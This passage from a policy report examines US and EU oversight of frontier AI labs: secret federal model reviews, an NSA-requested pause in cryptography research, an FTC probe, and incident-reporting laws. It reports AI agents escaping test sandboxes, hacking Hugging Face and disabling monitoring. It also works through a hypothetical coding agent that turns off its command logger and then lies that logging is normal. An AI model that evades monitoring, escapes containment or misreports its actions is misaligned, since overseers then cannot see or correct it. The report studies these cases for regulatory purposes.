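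The companies have kept sharing models. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini reported. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI said it set this limit because Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. It might have done the same without pressure from officials, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April when nobody was forcing it to.

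### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to write a framework for the voluntary reviews. The White House said on 3 August that the agencies had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies at the White House. People briefed on the meetings said that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and said that people from several parts of the administration would review them, according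 to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If that is right, a review could slow development, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. It would also give officials some control over internal use, which most AI laws barely cover.

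But the phrase might refer to government employees. The June order says the government's access should come with protections for developers' intellectual property and against insider risk, and strict limits on which officials can open a model would serve both purposes. The two readings would have nearly opposite effects on a developer, and outsiders can't tell which is correct without seeing the text.

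The White House gave little explanation for the secrecy. The June order classifies the cyber test but not the framework. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" doesn't mean the government will broadcast them to everyone. Secrecy makes sense for the test, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to look weaker than it is. That reasoning doesn't seem to apply to a definition of which companies the framework covers.

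Smaller developers objected most. Reports differ on how many companies attended. Nolan's source said only a handful did, while Forlini heard that various smaller firms were there. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says more than ten companies sent people. Most of the industry was absent by all of these accounts. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

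Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, could gain or lose from their exclusion. They avoid a 30-day wait, which helps them catch up with the leaders. But a hospital or bank may prefer a model that it believes the government has approved, and Nolan reports that some open developers fear losing customers this way. Some were also unsure whether they could submit a model.

The secrecy may also weaken the reviews. Companies that officials have not briefed may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The framework doesn't reach Chinese developers. It relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese companies don't share that wish.

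Critics with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable AI rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the job "where it can be seen and questioned".

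According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models. A company that lost its best product because of one official's letter could still prefer a strict statute, because it would know the statute's requirements in advance.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the White House had built a "soft compliance" system. She thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. That is probably true of the largest developers, but it may overstate the pressure on a company that sells nothing to the government and has few foreign customers.

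Congress also had trouble learning how the system worked. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to ask how officials assessed models and why they had restricted Anthropic's. The minority party usually can't compel answers to such questions. Democrats should gain that power in January 2027, because they won the November midterm elections and committee majorities can issue subpoenas.

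Outsiders can also use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarianism, sent requests to the Commerce Department's export bureau and the White House science office. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the full framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part, along with the equivalent records on Gold Eagle.

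One reason the group gave was a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. Protect Democracy said the public could not check whether any AI company had bought better treatment as long as the criteria and participants remained secret. It did not say that any company had done so. It also noted that Gold Eagle relied on legal protections for companies that share cyber-threat information, and that these protections would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

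The law gives agencies 20 working days to respond, so a response was due by 4 September. Agencies often take much longer, and they can withhold classified material, companies' confidential business information and internal advice. The exemption for classified material is hard to apply if, as the White House official implied, the framework is unclassified. The exemption for internal advice protects drafts, but courts generally do not let an agency use it to hide rules it is already applying. Protect Democracy therefore has a fairly good claim to the framework's text, but a weaker claim to details that developers supplied in confidence.

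CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the framework as of 10 September. Officials had told companies in August to expect a public event about it that month.

In December, VandeHei wrote that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He called this in some ways a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of the result. He named neither the models nor his sources, so the claim is hard to assess. If it is true, the government had been doing what its official denied in July, and "voluntary" describes only how a developer enters the process. Some of the rejections may have prevented serious harm and others may have been mistakes, but nobody outside the executive branch and the affected companies could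 tell which.

### The pause in cryptography research

By autumn the NSA was also asking companies to hold back research. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but mathematicians know of no practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. If someone found a good enough shortcut, private messages and bank payments would no longer be safe.

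By July, Mythos Preview had found some weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic first told the government and industry partners about them, and coordinated with the designers of HAWK, a digital-signature scheme, on how to disclose the flaw in their work. It then published the findings and helped produce a benchmark for others to test their own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Security researchers often give the people who must fix a flaw a head start before publishing it.

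The later discoveries were more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found mathematical flaws in widely used internet encryption. They had not broken it, but VandeHei reports that they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They told the NSA and CAISI, and the administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

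The public learned of this in stages. On 2 December, the NSA urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research at the NSA's request.

On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement that announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and that the flaws were no immediate threat to the public. They also defended testing their models' ability to break encryption, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

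A day later, Reuters cited two people who said Google had also paused. According to the report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement doesn't contradict Reuters, since a company can stop its researchers without announcing it. The companies probably paused, but the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and no company had confirmed it by 6 December.

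It is unclear whether the developers could have refused. The reports mention no legal order or threat. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to reserve the choice of who sees such work, and when. He was describing a decision that belongs to the government, and people don't usually talk that way about a request they feel free to turn down, though he may simply agree with the policy.

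The case for a short pause is good. Replacing the encryption in banks, phones and power stations takes years, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. A stolen attack method could do enormous damage in the meantime.

A longer pause is harder to defend. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison is rough, because a lead in general capability is not the same as a lead in breaking codes. Still, defenders also lose time when the researchers most likely to find the next flaw stop looking.

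The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it could use a secret flaw in popular encryption to spy until someone fixed it. Its public warning came sooner than the companies expected, which suggests that it has put protection first so far, but outsiders can't tell whether it held anything else back.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers in the 1980s

The NSA has tried a voluntary arrangement before. Governments did most serious work on codes until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful methods of their own. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work might break export law. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after an outcry.

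The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group of academics and an NSA lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to make changes or not to publish, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent arguing against any such restraint.

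As in 2026, officials used compulsion first and then asked for cooperation. A professor who received a polite request from the NSA in 1981 knew about the secrecy order, much as OpenAI knew about the export order.

But the earlier system left researchers much freer. The NSA asked to see finished papers, while in 2026 it reportedly asked companies to stop doing the research. A professor could read the 1981 proposal and Davida's objections to it before deciding whether to take part. Most professors also had little to fear from refusing, because they did not need the NSA as a customer or an export licence to teach.

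The NSA has a stronger case this time. Much of the academic work in the 1980s helped people build better codes, so delaying it mainly kept the public less secure. The 2026 findings could help people break codes that billions already rely on, and few cryptographers would want a working attack published before anyone could prepare.

Even then, companies found it harder to say no. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, that described two new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a reviewer had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. Xerox could legally have refused the NSA's request, but unlike Gilmore, it had a business to protect.

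The NSA may now want firmer rules. According to Geo News, it has shown AI companies proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said that some of the companies' non-American cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

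## The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer can, at least on paper, stop sharing models with the NSA, but the FTC can use a 1914 statute to demand a company's safety records without its consent. By late October 2026, the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI and testimony from Anthropic's executives, but had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

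### The probe so far

The FTC opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Both companies had reported that AI agents escaped from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra two days before the FTC's announcement because the model had done badly on safety tests.

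On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand more than 50 pages long. The agency requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

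The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but confirmed only Anthropic by name. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

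### What the FTC would have to prove

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that harm.

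Neither definition fits a runaway AI agent very well. The models that broke into websites were unreleased, so nobody had bought them, and the immediate victims were mostly organisations. To win an unfairness case, the FTC would have to show that careless testing was likely to hurt consumers and not just the websites' owners.

A deception case looks easier. If a company tells customers that it tests models in secure isolation, but its own records show that models repeatedly got out, the statement may have misled those customers. This may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as incident reports.

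But a company that explains its safeguards at length is more exposed to deception charges than one that promises nothing, because more of its statements could turn out to be false. The FTC could still accuse the quieter company of unfairness, but that would be harder to prove.

### How a demand works

The FTC's main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena. The commissioners first adopt a resolution that describes the investigation and lets staff use compulsory powers. A commissioner then signs each demand, which must state what conduct the agency is investigating and which law that conduct might violate. A demand can require documents, written answers or testimony under oath.

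A company that objects to a demand has to talk to FTC staff first, who often agree to narrow it or extend the deadline. The company can then petition the commission to limit or cancel the demand, usually within 20 days of receiving it. The commissioners who authorised the investigation normally decide the petition too.

If the FTC rejects the petition, the company can still refuse to comply. The FTC cannot punish it directly and has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company risks contempt penalties only if it then disobeys the court. This protection is limited, because judges mostly ask whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the demand is reasonably specific and whether the material is relevant. They rarely refuse to enforce a demand, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group.

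The FTC must keep the company's documents largely confidential. The public can't get them through a freedom-of-information request, and an FTC employee who leaks them commits a crime. The agency can use them in a lawsuit, and can share them with other law-enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. It can also give them to congressional committees, as long as it tells the company.

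These rules protect a company's documents better than its reputation. The FTC usually keeps quiet about its investigations, but it has confirmed some that attracted great public interest, including those into Equifax in 2017 and Facebook in 2018. A petition to cancel a demand also normally becomes public, with any trade secrets removed, so challenging a demand draws more attention to the company.

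The FTC may find nothing worth pursuing and close the investigation, often without explaining why. If it believes a company broke the law, it can sue in federal court or bring a case before its own administrative judge.

More often, the company settles by accepting a consent order. It usually admits nothing but agrees to follow certain rules, typically for 20 years, and to report regularly to the FTC. Many orders also require outside audits.

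Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites ABC News as noting that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. However, the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Once a company is under a consent order, each violation of that order can cost it more than $50,000. Facebook settled a privacy case in 2011 without paying a fine, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. If Anthropic or OpenAI settled on the usual terms, the FTC would have similar leverage over that company well into the 2040s.

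### Leverage before any finding

Besides the legal bills, an investigation can cost a company money by worrying its investors, long before anyone decides whether it did anything wrong. Suppose a company plans to raise $50 billion by selling shares, and news of an investigation makes buyers pay 1% less. It loses $500 million, and it won't get the money back if the FTC later closes the case. (The figures are invented, but Anthropic was planning one of the largest share offerings in history.)

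A settlement might also require the company to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' photos. For the company, an order to delete a frontier model would be worse than almost any fine. But the FTC would need to connect the violation to the model, which is much harder if the problem was a badly isolated test.

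The documents also give officials information they can use as leverage. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which wants AI companies to report incidents immediately. The law limits what he can do with the companies' files, but he will still know what he has read in them when the task force discusses what to demand from the companies. The FTC could also share files with other enforcement agencies, perhaps including the Commerce Department office that investigates export violations.

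The investigation could make companies less open. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed some of the incidents themselves, and another developer might keep quiet about an incident if it expects a 50-page demand in response. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News reported that the FTC also planned to ask for information from METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models. Developers may give outside testers less access if the FTC can get the results. But if disclosing an incident protected a company from investigation, a careless company could avoid all consequences by confessing.

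### The president's control over the commission

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from the same party. The president chose the chair but could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". These rules were meant to let a president shape the agency over time but not direct its cases.

President Trump weakened this arrangement in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. It required independent agencies to send their significant draft regulations to the White House for review and to consult it about their priorities. It also required their staff to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law, and let the White House budget office adjust their spending to fit the president's policies. The order doesn't require the FTC to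 get approval for an individual subpoena, but an FTC chair who has to discuss priorities with the White House is unlikely to investigate the country's leading AI companies against its wishes.

In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. She told NPR it was vital for the Supreme Court to preserve the agency's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

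The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them on behalf of the United States. He considered these executive powers, so the people who use them must answer to the president, who can fire them at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected a commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt fired from the FTC.

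Roberts's reasoning is close to the check argument. He thought that officials who answer only to each other are not accountable, whereas voters can hold a president responsible for what the officials do. He added that agencies free from the president often become more subservient to Congress instead. This is a reasonable defence of presidential control over public regulations, but it works less well for confidential investigations, which voters may never hear about.

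Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but pointed out that Congress had also given independent agencies power to make rules and decide disputes, which the president could now effectively use as well. Gorsuch doubted whether Congress would have handed over so much power if it had known this would happen. Trump described the decision as "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

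The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress could still take powers back from these agencies or require more than a simple majority for a commission to act. On a commission with members from both parties, such a rule could let the minority block action. But the president would probably veto a bill that reduced his power, as Gorsuch observed.

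The ruling does not show that Trump ordered the AI investigation. Trump chose Ferguson as chair, and a Republican majority could have approved the same subpoenas over Democratic objections. Still, a Democratic commissioner could have objected publicly. Ferguson also now knows that the president could fire him for closing a case the president wants to keep open, or for pursuing a company the president likes. Executives may conclude that pleasing the White House is the best way to end an FTC investigation, even if nobody there has said so.

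### When a court stopped an FTC demand

A company that thinks an investigation is retaliation can sue, as the media watchdog Media Matters did in 2025. It had reported that advertisements for major companies appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and two Republican state attorneys general started investigations that courts later blocked.

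The FTC sent its own demand in May 2025, as part of an investigation into whether groups had organised advertising boycotts. The demand covered Media Matters' budgets, its studies of online advertising, the data and code behind them, and its communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation, according to an order from the D.C. Circuit (2025). Ferguson and others had publicly said they were going after "leftists" who wanted to silence conservatives, according to *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by the ACLU of D.C., part of a civil-liberties group that supported Media Matters in court.

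The FTC argued that a judge couldn't consider the constitutional question until the agency asked a court to enforce the demand. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan disagreed and blocked the demand on 15 August 2025, finding that Media Matters could probably show that the FTC would not have sent it without a retaliatory motive, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to step in at this stage.

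Two of three appeals judges refused to suspend her order that October. The third, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel. The FTC warned that the ruling could harm other government investigations. The concern is fair because nearly every company that receives a demand has criticised the government at some point, and many would like to turn a document request into a long constitutional case.

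After a difficult hearing in April 2026, the FTC withdrew the demand. Media Matters (2026) says the agency also promised never to send the group a substantially similar one and confirmed in writing that the group was not a target of any investigation. The appeals court dismissed the case on 4 May without deciding whether Sooknanan was right.

Anthropic would find it harder than Media Matters to win this way. Media Matters is a non-profit group that mainly publishes criticism, and the FTC was asking directly about that criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI sell products to the public, and their models had attacked other people's computers, so the FTC could more easily argue that it would have investigated them anyway. Anthropic could point to Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon retaliated against it, but that would not prove that the FTC had the same motive.

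Delay is another problem. Media Matters got its injunction 87 days after the date of the demand and waited nearly a year for the settlement. A company about to sell shares might prefer to hand over the documents than wait. But its chances of getting into court early may have improved. Dreid (2026) reports in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre in spring 2026, and that Media Matters said the decision supported challenges to subpoenas before agencies try to enforce them.

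### Consumer protection or pressure

There is a good case that this is an ordinary consumer-protection investigation. The incidents were real, and the FTC requested the documents it would need to find out whether the companies had misled anyone. It also sent a demand to OpenAI, which has had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic has. State officials had similar concerns. Florida's attorney general asked a court to act against OpenAI in September, and several state attorneys general sued the company over its chatbot's safety on the same day the FTC sent its demands.

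But the investigation also fits a broader effort to pressure AI companies. Curi describes it as one of several steps the administration took to show them it would be firm. She later wrote that its focus on Anthropic seemed to support the company's warning to investors about disproportionate scrutiny. Walker reported that Ferguson had accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Ferguson has also said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. Someone could sincerely believe both, but the first complaint is about the companies' political arguments, which the FTC should not punish.

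The timing of the demand for testimony is fairly weak evidence, though it looks suspicious. The New York Post had reported on 30 September that Ferguson was preparing to make AI executives testify, almost four weeks before Anthropic's pitch to investors. It's harder to explain why the agency named only Anthropic that day, though the spokesperson may simply have been answering a question about Anthropic.

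Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The FTC might have received consumer complaints or an early warning about the breach. It might also have acted because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5, which had ended only three weeks before the disclosure. The resolution authorising the investigation and the staff's reasons for proposing it would help show which explanation is right.

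The full text of the demands would help too. Questions about how test models reached the internet would suggest an interest in safety, while questions about lobbying or public criticism of the president would look more like the Media Matters case. It also matters whether Google, Meta and xAI receive similar demands if they have had similar incidents. The FTC said it would send more demands, but by 26 October Anthropic and OpenAI were the only AI companies it had subpoenaed for documents.

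Any messages between Ferguson and the White House about the two companies would be the best evidence of motive, and congressional investigators have a better chance of getting them than the public. A settlement would be easier to judge because consent orders are public. Terms requiring both companies to isolate their test models and report escapes would fit the problem. If the FTC also tried to limit what Anthropic says about AI policy, consumer protection would be a poor explanation for that restriction.

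## Safety reporting under statute in California, New York and the European Union

The FTC chose which AI companies to question and what to ask them. California, New York and the European Union have instead passed laws that specify what frontier developers must report, who receives the reports and what happens if developers don't comply. Companies know these rules in advance and officials have less discretion, but officials may hear only about the kinds of events that legislators thought of.

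### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response.

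Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone could soon die or be badly hurt, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways that the law lists.
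3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, uses some of California's key definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will run the system and can write rules. Large developers will help pay for this oversight. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers dropped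 third-party audits and whistleblower protections during the negotiations and lowered the fines.

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the company must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

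A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines in place of "undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights to an outside system), ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

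| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Serious incidents and possible fixes, plus technical documents on request |
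| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in DFS | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports, all exempt from the public-records law | The state's public-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and material that could endanger safety | Trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information |
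| What the recipient may do | Review incidents and pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, state agencies and the federal government | Write rules, enforce some duties and accept federal incident-reporting standards instead | Demand documents, test models, require fixes, and restrict or withdraw a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
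| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and the DFS office | The Commission |
| The company's route to a court | The state must sue before it can collect a penalty | The company can defend a lawsuit, or ask a state court to review the office's decisions | The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, cut or raise a fine |
| What the public or legislature receives | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and an anonymised annual report on incidents | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and an annual report from the office | A list of models with systemic risk, summaries of training data and, under the code, some summaries of safety reports |

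Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies then check. But SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or demand a company's files, so the state mostly has to trust what companies disclose. In the European Union, the AI Office can test a model itself.

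### When a model switches off its monitor

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer at a large developer finds that a coding agent has been switching off the program that records its commands. The agent then reports that the recording is running normally. The developer uses this model only internally, and nobody has been hurt.

At first, only the company knows about the incident. Its lawyers read SB 53 and see that the first three kinds of incident don't apply, because there is no injury or catastrophe. The fourth might, because the agent deceived the company outside a test, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. One safety researcher might say it did, because an agent that hides its commands could do almost anything. Another might say the agent was only trying to finish a job faster. The company decides first, and it has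 an obvious reason to prefer the second view.

If the company decides that the incident counts, it must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The office can pass the report on to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to make the company switch the agent off. The attorney general can sue if the company reports late, makes a materially false statement about the risk or doesn't follow its own safety framework. The public might read an anonymised line about the incident in January 2028.

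If the company decides that it doesn't have to report the incident, the state may not learn of it until the next quarterly summary, and then only if the company has treated it as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment. The engineer could tell the attorney general sooner. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing staff who work on these risks for reporting what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law.

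In New York, the company would probably face much the same question, but would have until Thursday 4 March to report. The DFS office could then enforce some of the act's requirements itself, or the attorney general could go to court.

In Europe, the Commission might not learn of the incident. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, so a model used only internally may fall outside it. Even if the same model were sold in the EU, the incident would not count as serious, because nobody has suffered the kind of harm required. A company that signed the code might have to update its safety report on the model, and the AI Office would see the new version. If the agent had also copied its weights to an outside server, the company would have five days to report the breach.

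The three laws differ less once somebody gets hurt. If the agent broke into a hospital's systems and a patient died, California would count that as a loss of control that caused a death. The European code would require a report within ten days if the model was on the market, or two days if the attack seriously disrupted the hospital. So all three laws work best after harm has occurred, when the police and the newspapers probably know about it too. Officials can learn more from a near miss about what could go wrong next, but the developer can often keep it secret.

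### The hack that fell below California's threshold

California said that OpenAI's Hugging Face breach of July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions explain why, since hacking a company's servers usually injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, first wrote a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks the veto was a mistake. In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI may well have learned something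 from the hack. But it had already disclosed its own embarrassing incident, so a law that made its rivals report theirs would do it relatively little harm.

California didn't need SB 53 to take OpenAI to court. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state says this violated the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every kind of business (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Bonta also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change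 how it works and give up any profits from the practices in question.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is roughly right, SB 53's definition left out many useful warnings. Ziosi and colleagues also say California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

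Boone reports that Bonta based part of the case on OpenAI's own public disclosure, in early October, that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. It has a point, because Anthropic had also disclosed escapes. But Bonta could reasonably start with the company that had the best-known incident, and a judge will now test the evidence in public.

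### How much leverage each law gives officials

SB 53 gives officials very little to bargain with. A developer with annual turnover of $40 billion that committed four violations would owe California at most $4 million, or 0.01% of turnover. If the company thought there was a 5% chance of the full penalty, its expected loss would be $200,000. No official could use a threat of that size to make the company drop a product or stop criticising the governor.

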